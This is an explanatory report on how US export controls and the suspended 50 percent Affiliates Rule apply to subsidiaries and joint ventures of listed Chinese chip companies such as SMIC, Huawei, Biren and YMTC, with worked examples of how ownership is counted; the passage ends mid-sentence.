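# How far export controls on listed chip companies reach the firms they partly own

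## How export controls name companies, and where ownership enters

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on commercial and "dual-use" (both civilian and military) exports. Its rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its main authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. To get permission, an exporter applies to BIS for a license, which BIS approves or refuses.

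Some export controls apply to companies by name. BIS publishes lists of foreign parties, and exporters need a license to send specified items to them. A chip group may have dozens of subsidiaries (separately incorporated companies that it owns) and several joint ventures (companies that it owns together with partners), and BIS may have listed only some of them. Until September 2025, a parent's listing generally did not apply to its unlisted subsidiaries and joint ventures. For six weeks that autumn, the restrictions also covered foreign firms at least half owned by listed parties. Since then, the earlier rule has applied again, for the time being.

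### What a control can attach to

An item can be "subject to the EAR" and still need no license. The phrase means that the item falls under US jurisdiction. Under BIS's *Part 730*, the introductory part of the regulations, that jurisdiction covers purely civilian goods as well as dual-use ones. Only a relatively small percentage of exports and reexports need a license application. A box of ordinary steel screws from Ohio is subject to the EAR, but the exporter can ship it to most foreign buyers without a license.

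The EAR also cover US-made items after they leave the United States. If a German distributor resells a US-made chip to a customer in Vietnam, for example, the resale is a "reexport" and the EAR still apply. Foreign-made goods that have never been in the United States can also fall under the EAR, either because they contain more than a set minimum of controlled US content or because a foreign direct product rule covers goods made with US technology, software or equipment. The direct product rules matter more for chips, since a processor from a Taiwanese factory may contain no US parts but still be made with US machines and design software. Some of these rules depend on the customer. BIS marks certain listed companies with a footnote, and a wider range of foreign-made goods needs a license when one of those companies is involved.

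Whether a license is necessary turns on the facts of the sale. The step-by-step guide in BIS's *Part 732* has the exporter ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (A fifth question covers conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons-proliferation project.)

Whether an export needs a license usually depends on both the item and its destination. An exporter looks the item up on the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology, finds the reasons for control, and checks those against a chart of countries. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list, such as screws, are labeled EAR99. Advanced AI chips have their own entries on the list. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed a license to send them to about 40 countries before BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia,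 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on November 19, 2026.

The same November rule also controls end use. It requires a license anywhere in the world for advanced AI chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data center that provides certain customers with a combined total of more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. These customers are companies with headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes Group D:5 as the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, including Hong Kong. Ownership therefore already affects whether AI chips need a license, whatever happens to the 50 percent rule.

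Export controls can also apply to named end users. Unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) specifies otherwise, these controls cover everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including items that are not on the Commerce Control List. A box of screws that could go to almost anyone else without a license needs one if the buyer is a listed company whose entry covers all items subject to the EAR.

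### How the Entity List works

The Entity List matters most for chip companies. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Kharon, which sells corporate ownership data, has counted 3,396 parties on the list.

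The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds an entry by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to modify or remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if the others vote to remove it.

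The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. That wording comes from the background section of the Affiliates Rule, the 50 percent rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2025). The standard is fairly low. The company need not have broken any export rule, and its activities need not have involved US goods. But the committee must find facts about the company itself, whereas an ownership rule restricts a firm because of who owns it, without any finding about the firm. Much of the argument over the 50 percent rule is about whether ownership is a sensible substitute for such a finding.

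Each entry on the Entity List has its own license requirement, which sets the items that need a license, and its own review policy, which sets how BIS will treat applications. Some entries cover every item subject to the EAR, while others cover only catalogue items, or only some of those. The most common review policy is a presumption of denial, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). Other companies get case-by-case review. License exceptions, the standing permissions that let many controlled exports go ahead without an application, are almost never available. These differences between entries complicate matters when two listed companies with different entries own a firm together.

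The license requirement applies when a listed company is the purchaser, intermediate consignee (such as a forwarding agent), ultimate consignee or end user in a transaction. An exporter with an acceptable customer therefore still needs a license if a listed freight forwarder handles the goods on the way. The Entity List does not forbid buying from a listed company or otherwise dealing with one, though BIS treats any such dealing as a red flag that calls for further inquiry. The list includes no US persons. BIS also lists some addresses without naming a company, for instance when several listed companies share the same premises, and the license requirement then applies if any party to a transaction uses such an address.

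A listed company that wants to be removed writes to the committee with its reasons and supporting documents. The committee has 30 days from receiving the request, but BIS conducts an internal review first, and the restrictions stay in place until the government publishes the removal. In November 2025, for example, the committee removed Chinese and Hong Kong units of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic components. Removal lifts only the restrictions that came with the listing, so an item that needs a license for China anyway still needs one.

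Another BIS list, the Military End-User List, names companies that BIS has identified as military end users, and exporters need a license to send them certain items. BIS opened the list in December 2020 with 102 names, 57 of them in China and 45 in Russia (BIS 2020). The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) separately runs harsher financial sanctions, which bar Americans from dealing with the named parties at all without authorization. OFAC has long applied its sanctions to firms that those parties own 50 percent or more of, and BIS took its 50 percent rule from that practice.

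### The companies behind an AI chip

Making an AI chip usually takes several companies, which is partly why a list of names is hard to keep current. A designer such as Nvidia develops the processor but owns no factory that could make it. A foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC, the largest, forms the circuits on silicon wafers in a fabrication plant, or fab. Memory makers such as SK Hynix in South Korea supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and a packager joins the two into a finished unit and tests it. The foundry and the memory maker both depend on toolmakers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Applied Materials in the United States, and on suppliers of materials such as blank wafers, specialty gases and the light-sensitive chemicals used in patterning.

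China has companies at every stage, though at several stages they are well behind the leaders. Huawei designs AI processors, SMIC is the country's largest foundry, and CXMT makes memory. A restriction on one of them does not by itself restrict its suppliers or customers. BIS has written some controls for particular links in the chain. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, for example, that the November 2026 rule requires foundries and packagers to get a license before transferring certain advanced chips if the regulations do not treat the designer as "approved" or "authorized".

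Chinese chip groups often hold their fabs in separate companies with outside shareholders, mainly to share the expense. An advanced fab costs billions of dollars and takes years to earn anything back, and few Chinese chip companies could pay for several alone. The Big Fund, the national chip investment fund that the government set up in 2014, buys shares directly in individual factory companies. City governments do the same through their own investment companies to bring the plant and its jobs to their city. The chip company puts in part of the capital, shares the early losses, and generally runs the factory. SMIC has built fabs in Beijing and Shanghai this way, and it may hold a bare majority of such a company or less than half.

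SMIC formed its Beijing joint venture in 2013, and BIS did not add SMIC to the Entity List until December 2020, so joint ventures of this kind are not always a way around US controls. The structure has the same legal consequence whatever the motive. The factory that receives a machine is often not the listed company, which may own only part of the factory.

### Branches, subsidiaries and the legally distinct standard

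Today, the "legally distinct" standard determines which companies a listing covers. A listing covers the named company and anything that is legally part of it. A separately incorporated company is covered only if BIS lists it too, even if the named company owns all of it.

The Federal Register text of the Affiliates Rule explains the standard by comparing a branch with a subsidiary. If a listed company opens a branch across town under a different name, the branch is still legally part of the company, so an exporter who sells to it needs whatever license the company's entry requires. If the company instead incorporates the same operation as a subsidiary, with the same staff in the same building, the listing no longer covers it, though the shared address would still be a red flag. Whether the listing applies depends on how the operation is registered, regardless of what it does or who controls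 it.

BIS likewise does not extend a listing to sister companies, which share a parent with the listed company, and it extends a listing to the parent only if the entry provides for it. That is why BIS could list Arrow's units in China and Hong Kong without restricting Arrow itself.

The treatment of branches in other countries is less clear. According to the Federal Register text, the old standard reached a related body only if it was in the same country as the listed company. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports an example BIS gave while the rule was in force, in which a listed company in China has a sales office in Malaysia that was normally outside the listing before the rule. Yet the FAQs that BIS reissued when it suspended the rule define branches as part of the listed company and do not mention countries. The two statements are hard to reconcile,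 and a careful exporter would treat the Malaysian office as covered.

A subsidiary that is not itself listed is probably breaking the law if it acts as an agent, front or shell to obtain goods that the listed company could not otherwise buy, and so is an exporter who knowingly goes ahead with the sale. BIS also encourages anyone who knows that a customer is an affiliate of a listed company to check that it is a separate legal entity and that the goods will stay with it. Unlike a license requirement, this obligation depends on the exporter's judgment of what will happen to the goods after delivery. If nothing suggests that they will move on to the listed company, the sale can proceed under the ordinary rules for the item and the destination.

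The standard lets an exporter do most of its compliance work by checking names against a published list. But a listed company can form a new subsidiary much faster than a committee of four or five departments can list it, and BIS gave this as a main reason for changing the standard. The Affiliates Rule extends Entity List and Military End-User List restrictions to any foreign firm in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies.

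BIS suspended the 50 percent rule effective November 10, 2025. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* reports that on November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, without changing the rule's substance. As of December 2026, Entity List restrictions therefore apply only to the named company and its branches. The 50 percent rule is due to return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

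## New subsidiaries outside the list

A listing covers only the named company, so the same sequence tends to repeat. After BIS lists a company, the company registers a new subsidiary, which can buy from American suppliers because it is unlisted. BIS may later notice the subsidiary and ask the End-User Review Committee to list it too, but by then the group may have registered another.

A listed group can legally register a new subsidiary, and buying through it is also legal if the goods stay there. The group can keep doing this until the subsidiary is itself listed, which can take years, and the listing does not undo earlier purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 companies on December 2, 2024, but let suppliers complete deliveries that were already on their way, in most cases until January 2, 2025.

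A late listing can still hurt a factory, because chipmaking machines need spare parts, software and service for years. Once BIS lists the factory, its suppliers need a license to provide any of these that are subject to the EAR. The effect is probably much smaller on a company that has bought AI processors, which need little from the seller after delivery.

### SMIC and Huawei

In 2025 The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business, tried to count the subsidiaries that a 50 percent rule would add. It used corporate data from its sister company WireScreen to identify subsidiaries in which SMIC or Huawei had a majority stake, and found more than 130 that the rule could affect. The number probably leaves out subsidiaries that BIS had already listed, since Huawei alone had more than 140 of those. Each company also counts equally, whether it is a small sales office or a $5 billion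 factory.

BIS has had a harder time keeping up with Huawei. It has been listing Huawei subsidiaries since 2019, including dozens abroad, but many of the company's more than 120 overseas subsidiaries were still unlisted in 2025. Overseas subsidiaries matter because chips and chipmaking equipment can reach China through third countries.

SMIC's unlisted subsidiaries stand out more for their size than their number. BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 together with 10 subsidiaries, and The Wire China counts two more that BIS added in 2024. SMIC incorporated two of its largest subsidiaries, with $10.5 billion of registered capital between them, after the 2020 listing, and another, with $5 billion, only days before it. None of the three was on the list when The Wire China checked. Registered capital is the amount that shareholders have committed to put into a company, so it is a fair guide to the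 size of the factory they planned, but not to what the factory has bought.

These figures match three factory companies in SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026). Semiconductor Manufacturing Oriental Corporation (SMOC) has registered capital of $5.5 billion, and companies in Beijing (SMBC) and Tianjin (SMTC) have $5 billion each. At the end of 2025, SMIC owned 69.97 percent of SMOC, 54.04 percent of SMBC and all of SMTC, so all three would be covered affiliates if the 50 percent rule were in force. None is among the 140 companies BIS added in December 2024 or the 11 older SMIC entries it revised the same day. SMIC still named all three among its companies in an August 2026 filing.

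SMIC's accounts, which are newer than WireScreen's count, list 28 subsidiaries at the end of 2025. Eight of them appear to match names that BIS had listed by December 2024, allowing for differences in translation, which leaves about 20 that were not listed by then. One of the 20 is American and so cannot be on the Entity List. SMIC owned more than half of each of the other 19, but only SMOC, SMBC and SMTC make chips. The rest are nine holding companies, four marketing companies, a trading company and two schools. BIS may have listed some of the 19 since December 2024. If SMIC has so few unlisted subsidiaries, most of the 130 that WireScreen counted must belong to Huawei.

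An exporter could easily miss the new subsidiaries that matter. In November 2025, OpenSanctions' *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation*, a page in a public database of sanctions and export-control lists, showed 12 SMIC holdings and marked seven of them as export controlled. SMOC, SMBC and SMTC were not among the 12.

### Biren's new companies

Biren designs AI processors in Shanghai. BIS put it on the Entity List in October 2023, which restricted its access to advanced chips and US technology, according to Caixin Global's *Cash Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025). Kharon reports that BIS listed more than half a dozen of Biren's subsidiaries at the same time.

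Within weeks Biren had two more wholly owned subsidiaries. Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that Shanghai Biren Semiconductor Technology was founded on October 31, 2023, and Shanghai Aoyan Technology on November 7. Kharon found that the registered business of both companies includes chip design, and that Shanghai Biren Semiconductor's also includes "technology import and export". A year and a half later, neither company faced any US restrictions.

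An exporter who screens customers by name would probably look more closely at Shanghai Biren Semiconductor, because BIS treats a near match with a listed name as a red flag. The exporter is then supposed to compare other details, such as the company's officers and business activities. Shanghai Aoyan shares no distinctive word with its parent's name, so an exporter searching by name would have no reason to look further.

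There is little evidence that either company has bought American goods for Biren, though the timing looks suspicious. Kharon describes a risk of diversion but does not report a purchase. Biren had already set up two subsidiaries earlier in 2023, before the listing, so new ones were not unusual. By the end of 2025, it had paid in only 120,000 yuan (about $17,000) of Shanghai Biren Semiconductor's registered capital of 10 million yuan, too little to buy much. Shanghai Aoyan, however, had its full registered capital of 60 million yuan (about $8.5 million).

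Biren's balance sheet supports the same conclusion. The listed parent held all of the group's inventory, worth 949 million yuan, and about 92 percent of its property and equipment by value. If the new subsidiaries have bought much American hardware, most of it must have gone to the parent, and transferring it without a license would already be illegal. These figures would not show purchases of design software, which a chip designer needs at least as much as hardware.

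Kharon also reports that Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models, set up a wholly owned software company five weeks after BIS listed Zhipu. This subsidiary was better funded, with paid-in capital of 450 million yuan ($63 million), and had some of the same leaders as Zhipu. Here too, Kharon infers the risk from the timing and the line of business.

### Listing the subsidiary as well

BIS can list a subsidiary by name, but the December 2024 additions show how laborious that is. Many of the 140 companies added belong to the same few groups. Eleven entries carry the name of Skyverse, which makes inspection equipment for chip factories, and nine carry that of Naura, a large Chinese toolmaker. BIS had to list Naura companies in Beijing, Hefei, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Wuhan, Wuxi and Xi'an separately, and Naura could still register a new subsidiary that was not on the list.

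Two of the 140 had links to SMIC: Northern Integrated Circuit Technology Innovation Center in Beijing and SMIC Advanced Technology R&D in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that both had acquired or tried to acquire US tools or components that risked supporting advanced chip production at listed companies' factories. This is better evidence than a suspicious founding date because it concerns actual or attempted purchases. But BIS did not identify the tools or claim that any had reached a listed company's factory, and it made the finding four years after listing SMIC.

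These are presumably the two additions that The Wire China counts as SMIC subsidiaries. But the Beijing center is not among the subsidiaries in SMIC's 2025 accounts, so a rule based on majority ownership might not have covered it. Listing by name avoids this problem because the committee does not need to show any particular stake. Semiconductor Manufacturing South China Corporation and Ningbo Semiconductor International both have their own entries, though SMIC owned only 40.06 percent of the first and 14.83 percent of the second at the end of 2025. In December 2024 the committee also listed ten firms because of the risk that they would help Huawei's chipmaking, without any finding that Huawei owned them.

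The committee can also list a company that has not yet bought anything. A significant risk of future involvement is enough, and the committee listed Wuhan Xinxin, a chip manufacturer, on that ground in the same rule. In principle it could list a new subsidiary on the day the subsidiary is registered, but officials first have to find out that each company exists and then build a separate case against it.

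### Agents, fronts and shell companies

Until BIS lists a subsidiary, the main legal barrier is General Prohibition 10 of the EAR. It forbids anyone to sell, transport, finance or otherwise service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with that item. ArentFox Schiff describes it as a catchall that also applies when someone has reason to know of a violation.

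Suppose an American supplier sells a server to an unlisted Biren subsidiary that plans to pass it on to Biren. Because Biren is listed, handing over the server without a license is a violation, even though both companies are in China. If the supplier knows of the plan, its own sale is a violation too, as is a bank's knowing financing of the deal. Anyone who helps may also be liable for causing, aiding or abetting the violation. None of this depends on ownership, and BIS applies the same reasoning to a front company with no corporate connection to the listed one.

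The difficulty is usually proving the supplier's knowledge. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by refusing to look at obvious signs. But a customer's being owned by a listed company does not by itself prove knowledge, and a supplier that makes reasonable inquiries and gets plausible answers can ship. A supplier that is still unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The government's task is much easier when the customer itself is listed, because a supplier that ships without the required license can be liable even if it did not know about the listing.

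Another weakness would remain even with better evidence, because a front company obtains goods for someone else and a new factory company has no need to pass anything on. If SMOC buys an American machine and makes chips with it in its own factory, SMOC is the real end user. SMIC benefits as the owner of about 70 percent of SMOC, but that does not make SMOC a front. (Other controls on chipmaking tools depend on what a factory produces, and may require a license whoever owns it.) Similarly, a Biren subsidiary with its own engineers could use American design software for its own work.

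General Prohibition 10 is therefore useful against companies that exist to buy machines and hand them to a listed firm, but it does little against a group that puts its real operations into new companies. For SMIC, the new operating companies are probably the bigger gap in the controls. Its three unlisted factory companies have $15.5 billion of registered capital between them, and they have good reason to keep the machines they buy.

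### Can a subsidiary be harmless?

The usual objection to restricting every majority-owned subsidiary is that some of them are harmless. SMIC, for example, owns two private schools, one in Beijing and one in Shanghai. According to The Wire China, they were founded in 2001 for employees' children but now also take other pupils and offer American Advanced Placement courses. The Beijing school employs 300 teachers, 50 of them from abroad. SMIC's accounts show that it owns 100 percent of both schools, so the 50 percent rule would cover them.

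The Wire China suggested that this could lead to restrictions on Americans who work at the schools. That seems unlikely, because the Entity List controls the supply of goods, software and technology and does not regulate employment as such. The schools' suppliers would be more affected, because an American company would need a license to send the schools a microscope or a projector, and BIS generally presumes that it will deny applications involving SMIC.

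At an event in May 2025, Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under President Biden, described what he called the real argument on the other side. He said that goods may harm national security if they go to one division of a company but not if they go to another, and that for a government that wants to restrict only what is necessary, "this can get tricky".

The schools are not typical of SMIC's unlisted subsidiaries. Most of the others are holding and marketing companies that probably buy few American goods of any kind, so restricting them would do little good or harm. Hulintong Industrial (Shanghai), which SMIC wholly owns, is a harder case because it trades semiconductor products. There is no sign that it has obtained anything improperly, but a trading company can order chips without the order seeming odd.

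The Bureau of Industry and Security replies that listed companies could create new subsidiaries to deceive exporters into supplying them. It makes this argument in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the text of the now suspended Affiliates Rule. On this view, a subsidiary's innocent business offers little reassurance, because its owner can have it order something else at any time. The argument is convincing for a company like Hulintong, but less so for a school, since any supplier would be alarmed if a school ordered an etching machine.

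Some unlisted subsidiaries are a concern because of their own customers. Kharon investigated Shanghai Suochen, an engineering-software company that BIS listed in September 2025 along with one direct subsidiary. Suochen also held majority stakes in two unlisted Chinese companies further down the ownership chain. Ningbo Masijie, 55 percent owned, had bid in 2020 to supply a control system to the Chinese navy's aviation university and in 2024 for another military contract. Beijing Fudi Guangtong, 52 percent owned, had supplied the military with training equipment in 2022. BIS could have listed either company for its own conduct but had not. Suochen also controlled small companies in Britain and Hungary whose registered business was ordinary programming, and the 50 percent rule would apply equally to all four.

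BIS's Affiliates Rule lets the committee exempt one or all of a listed company's affiliates if it finds no significant risk of diversion, and an affiliate can request this itself. But an exemption changes an existing entry, so it needs the committee's unanimous vote, which even the schools might not get. While the rule is suspended, no subsidiary needs an exemption.

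## Counting ownership through tiers and joint ventures

SMIC's two schools are easy to classify under the 50 percent rule because SMIC wholly owns them. A joint venture is harder to classify because several partners own it, and one of them may itself be a joint venture. To apply the Affiliates Rule, an exporter has to determine from all of these stakes whether the rule covers the venture.

This way of counting comes from OFAC, which has used it for financial sanctions since 2014. BIS suspended its own version for a year, then extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, so for now, whether a chip venture is above or below the 50 percent threshold does not affect what it can buy.

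### The test, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security counts stakes that listed parties hold "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". Firms that the rule already covers count as owners too, so coverage can pass from one tier of companies to the next. The test is therefore a loop:

1. Put every listed party in a set.
2. For each foreign firm outside the set, add up the stakes that members of the set hold in it directly. If the total is 50 percent or more, put the firm in the set.
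3. Repeat step 2 with the larger set until a full round adds no more firms.

In symbols, let C be the set and s(i, F) the percentage of firm F that owner i holds directly. Firm F joins C when

Σ s(i, F) ≥ 50, adding over every owner i in C.

Adding a firm to the set can raise another firm's total but never lower it, so the exporter gets the same answer whatever order it checks the firms in. The loop must end, because every round except the last adds at least one firm. Almost the same calculation, known as the "company control" problem, is a textbook example in computer science of a database query that refers to its own results.

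A 50 percent stake is enough for the rule to apply, so an equal joint venture between a listed company and an unlisted partner is a covered affiliate. This is easy to miss if one thinks of the rule as applying to "majority-owned" firms.

Stakes held by owners on different lists are added together. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Introduces New Affiliates Rule Significantly Expanding Entity List, MEU List* (2025) gives the example of a firm in which a company on the Entity List owns 2 percent and a company on the Military End-User List owns 48 percent. Together, they reach the 50 percent threshold. Stakes held by parties under certain OFAC sanctions programs also count. A stake does not count merely because its owner operates at an address on the Entity List. Stakes held by military end users that BIS has not named do not count either.

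The rule covers only foreign firms, so it is unclear how it applies when an American company is in the middle of an ownership chain. Suppose a listed Chinese company owns a Delaware holding company that owns a factory in Malaysia. The rule does not cover the holding company, so the holding company's ownership does not bring the factory under the rule. But the Chinese company still owns the factory indirectly in the ordinary sense, so the rule's word "indirectly" probably covers the factory. None of the worked examples in the rule's text has an American company in the chain.

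Only ownership counts toward the total, not control. If a listed company owns 40 percent of a firm and chooses most of its directors, its stake still counts as 40 percent, though BIS treats such ties as a warning sign.

### Where the method came from

OFAC did not always add stakes together. Its February 2008 guidance presumed that a blocked person (someone whose assets Americans must freeze) had an interest in any entity in which that person owned 50 percent or more. According to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*, OFAC then told companies informally that it would not combine the smaller stakes of several blocked persons. Two blocked persons could therefore each own 49 percent of a company without the company being blocked.

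On August 13, 2014, OFAC began applying the 50 percent threshold to the combined holdings of all blocked persons, under its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property Are Blocked* (2014). Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* (2014) points out that this reversed answers OFAC had recently published on its Russia and Ukraine sanctions, and that OFAC gave companies no transition period.

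BIS adopted OFAC's method of adding owners' stakes together but had to change the reasoning behind it. If blocked persons together own half of a company, OFAC treats them as having an interest in everything the company owns. Export controls do not freeze property, so BIS removed the language about property interests and argued instead that a half-owned firm might divert goods to its listed owners. This argument is weaker when the half is made up of several owners' stakes than when one owner holds it all. Two listed companies with 25 percent each may be rivals, and neither can make the firm hand anything over without help from other shareholders.

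BIS chose 50 percent largely because exporters already used that figure to comply with OFAC's sanctions, and it asked for public comments on whether the threshold should be lower. One precedent for a lower threshold is a Russia sanctions directive that OFAC amended in October 2017, which refers to ownership of 33 percent or more, or of a majority of the voting interests.

### OFAC's five examples

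OFAC published five examples of indirect ownership with the 2014 guidance and included them in *Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interest in Property are Blocked* (2017). In each, X is a blocked person and A, B and C are companies. The last column shows X's stake calculated by multiplying the stakes down each chain and adding the results, which is not how OFAC counts.

| | Who owns what | OFAC's answer | X's share by multiplication |
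|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X owns 50% of A. A owns 50% of B. | B is blocked | 25% of B |
| 2 | X owns 50% of A and 50% of B. A and B each own 25% of C. | C is blocked | 25% of C |
| 3 | X owns 50% of A and 10% of B. A owns 40% of B. | B is blocked | 30% of B |
| 4 | X owns 50% of A and 25% of B. A and B each own 25% of C. | C is not blocked | 18.75% of C |
| 5 | X owns 25% of A and 25% of B. A and B each own 50% of C. | C is not blocked | 25% of C |

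In example 3, X owns half of A, so A is blocked. All of A's 40 percent of B then counts, and X's own 10 percent brings the total to 50 percent. In example 4, A is blocked and its 25 percent of C counts, but X owns too little of B for B's stake to count, so the total stays at 25 percent. In example 5, X's total is zero even though it owns a quarter of both A and B, which together own all of C, because neither A nor B is blocked.

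X has a 25 percent economic interest in the bottom company in examples 1, 2 and 5, but OFAC blocks that company only in examples 1 and 2. If OFAC multiplied stakes, it would not block the bottom company in any of the five examples.

BIS gives a similar example in the text of its rule. Companies A and B are listed, and own 35 percent and 15 percent of Company C. The total is exactly 50, so C is a covered affiliate. C in turn owns 50 percent of Company D, which makes D a covered affiliate too, although A and B together have only a 25 percent economic interest in it. For coverage it makes no difference which of the two listed companies has the larger stake. (The two have different license terms, and C gets the stricter ones.)

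### Why BIS does not multiply the stakes

Multiplying the ownership stakes at each tier gives the share of a firm's profits that would eventually reach the listed owner. If a listed company owns half of a firm, which owns half of a second firm, which owns half of a third, the listed company has a claim on 12.5 percent of the third firm's profits. The rule covers all three firms. If a listed company instead owns 49 percent of a holding company that owns all of a factory, it has a claim on 49 percent of the factory's profits, almost four times as much, but the rule covers neither the holding company nor the factory.

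A company votes all the shares it holds in another company, however its own owners divide the profits, so someone who controls a holding company can vote its entire stake in a factory. That influence matters more for export controls than a share of the factory's dividends, because it better indicates who could get a machine or a shipment of chips moved.

Owning half of a company does not always give control of it. In an equal joint venture, either partner can usually block a decision but neither can force one, so in a chain of three such ventures the listed company might have to persuade a different partner at each tier. The 50 percent rule does not account for this. It also treats a 49 percent shareholder as having no control over the next tier, even if no other shareholder owns more than a few percent. The method seems reasonable where the listed company has a clear majority at every tier,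 but much less so where its stakes are close to 50 percent.

OFAC's way of calculating indirect ownership also confuses people who advise on sanctions for a living. TURBOFAC, a research service on sanctions law, calls it "extremely idiosyncratic". JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* correctly explains that a firm mostly owned by a blocked company is also blocked, but then multiplies two 60 percent stakes in a chain to calculate the blocked person's "effective" ownership as 36 percent. A reader who compared that figure with the 50 percent threshold would clear the firm at the bottom of the chain, which OFAC blocks.

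Baker McKenzie warns against diluting ownership stakes at each tier when applying export controls. It cites BIS's answer to a question about two successive 50 percent holdings, in which BIS requires a license for the firm at the bottom. ArentFox Schiff notes that anyone applying for a license under the rule must state what percentage the listed parties own and explain the calculation.

### UNIC Capital

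Whether the rule covers UNIC Capital, an investment firm that helps finance China's chip industry, depends on how ownership is counted. The Wire China reported in 2025, before BIS published the rule, that SMIC owned 49.5 percent of UNIC. That stake alone was just too small to make UNIC a covered affiliate. The other main shareholder was Tsinghua Unigroup, a large chip and technology group. Wise Road Capital, an investment firm that BIS had listed in December 2024, owned 12.6 percent of Unigroup.

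The Wire China multiplied Wise Road's stake down the chain, added SMIC's, and got 55.7 percent. Working backward, Unigroup must have owned about 49 percent of UNIC:

49.5 + (12.6% × 49) ≈ 55.7

The Wire China warned that the outcome would depend on how BIS defined ownership. Under the method BIS adopted, Wise Road's 12.6 percent stake in Unigroup is too small to make Unigroup a covered affiliate, so Unigroup's stake in UNIC does not count. The total is therefore 49.5 percent, which leaves UNIC outside the rule. This assumes, as The Wire China's calculation does, that BIS has not listed Unigroup. If Unigroup were listed, its whole stake would count and the total would be about 98 percent.

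Wise Road is the general partner of eight partnerships that together own 69.87 percent of Unigroup's sole parent. They are listed in HKEX's *主要股東* ("Substantial Shareholders"), a chapter of a draft prospectus that Unisplendour, a technology company in which Unigroup owns 28 percent, filed in Hong Kong in December 2025. One of the partnerships owns 12.61 percent, which is presumably the 12.6 percent stake in The Wire China's count.

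A general partner runs a partnership, but other investors may have put in most of the money. The largest of the eight partnerships owns 20.04 percent of Unigroup's parent, and Wise Road owns only about 39.8 percent of that partnership. Wise Road and another partnership it runs together own less than 39 percent of the partnership that holds 12.61 percent of the parent. Neither of these two partnerships would be a covered affiliate if BIS counts only capital. The other six own 37.22 percent of the parent, so even if Wise Road owned most of each, the stakes counted as its own would total less than 50 percent.

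Hong Kong's securities law, by contrast, treats Wise Road as having an interest in the full 69.87 percent. If BIS did the same, both Unigroup and UNIC would be covered affiliates. The text of the Affiliates Rule does not explain what it means to own a partnership. BIS has said that the rule is about ownership, not control, so measuring ownership by capital is probably the better reading. Under that reading, UNIC is outside the rule.

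The ownership total is half a percentage point from the threshold, so another listed investor in the same chain could still change the result. AVCJ's *China investigates Sino IC Capital executives* names JAC Capital alongside Wise Road in the consortium that took part in Unigroup's restructuring. To assess this one customer, an exporter would also have to check JAC Capital's status and holdings.

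### Firms that own each other

The loop gives a clear answer when ownership runs in one direction. But when companies own shares in each other, the wording of the rule can support two answers.

Suppose a listed company, L, owns 20 percent of each of two firms, P and Q. P and Q also own 30 percent of each other, and unconnected investors own the remaining half of each firm.

If the exporter starts with the list, only L's stakes count. L owns 20 percent of P and 20 percent of Q, so neither firm joins the set and the loop stops. If the exporter instead starts by assuming that the rule covers both firms, L's 20 percent of P and Q's 30 percent add up to 50, which makes P a covered affiliate. L's and P's stakes in Q add up to the same total, so Q is covered too, and the result matches the starting assumption.

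Multiplication gives a third figure. Let x be L's full economic share of P, including what it owns through Q. The two firms are in the same position, so L has the same share of Q, and

x = 20% + (30% × x)

which gives x = 20/70, or about 28.6 percent. That is more than L's direct stake, because some of each firm's profits go round the circle and come back, but it is still far below half.

Neither BIS's text nor OFAC's five examples include firms that own each other. Starting the count from a listed company is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. OFAC and BIS both begin their examples with a restricted owner and work down. The circular reading also leads to absurd results, because two firms that owned 50 percent of each other would both be covered affiliates even if no listed company owned shares in either.

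If L buys enough shares to own 50 percent of P, both P and Q become covered. P becomes a covered affiliate, so its 30 percent of Q now counts. Together with the 20 percent L already holds, that brings Q's total to 50 percent, even though L has bought no more shares in Q.

### Joint ventures close to the line

Several large Chinese chip factories belong to joint ventures in which the listed partner owns barely more than half. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory for data storage, has been on the Entity List since December 2022. A new company was founded to build the third phase of its Wuhan operations on September 5, 2025, 24 days before the Affiliates Rule took effect. According to company-registry data in EEFocus' *长江存储落子三期项目，扩产欲夺全球 NAND 15%份额，定价权在望* (2025), YMTC owned 50.19 percent of the new company and an investment company backed by Hubei province owned 49.81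 percent.

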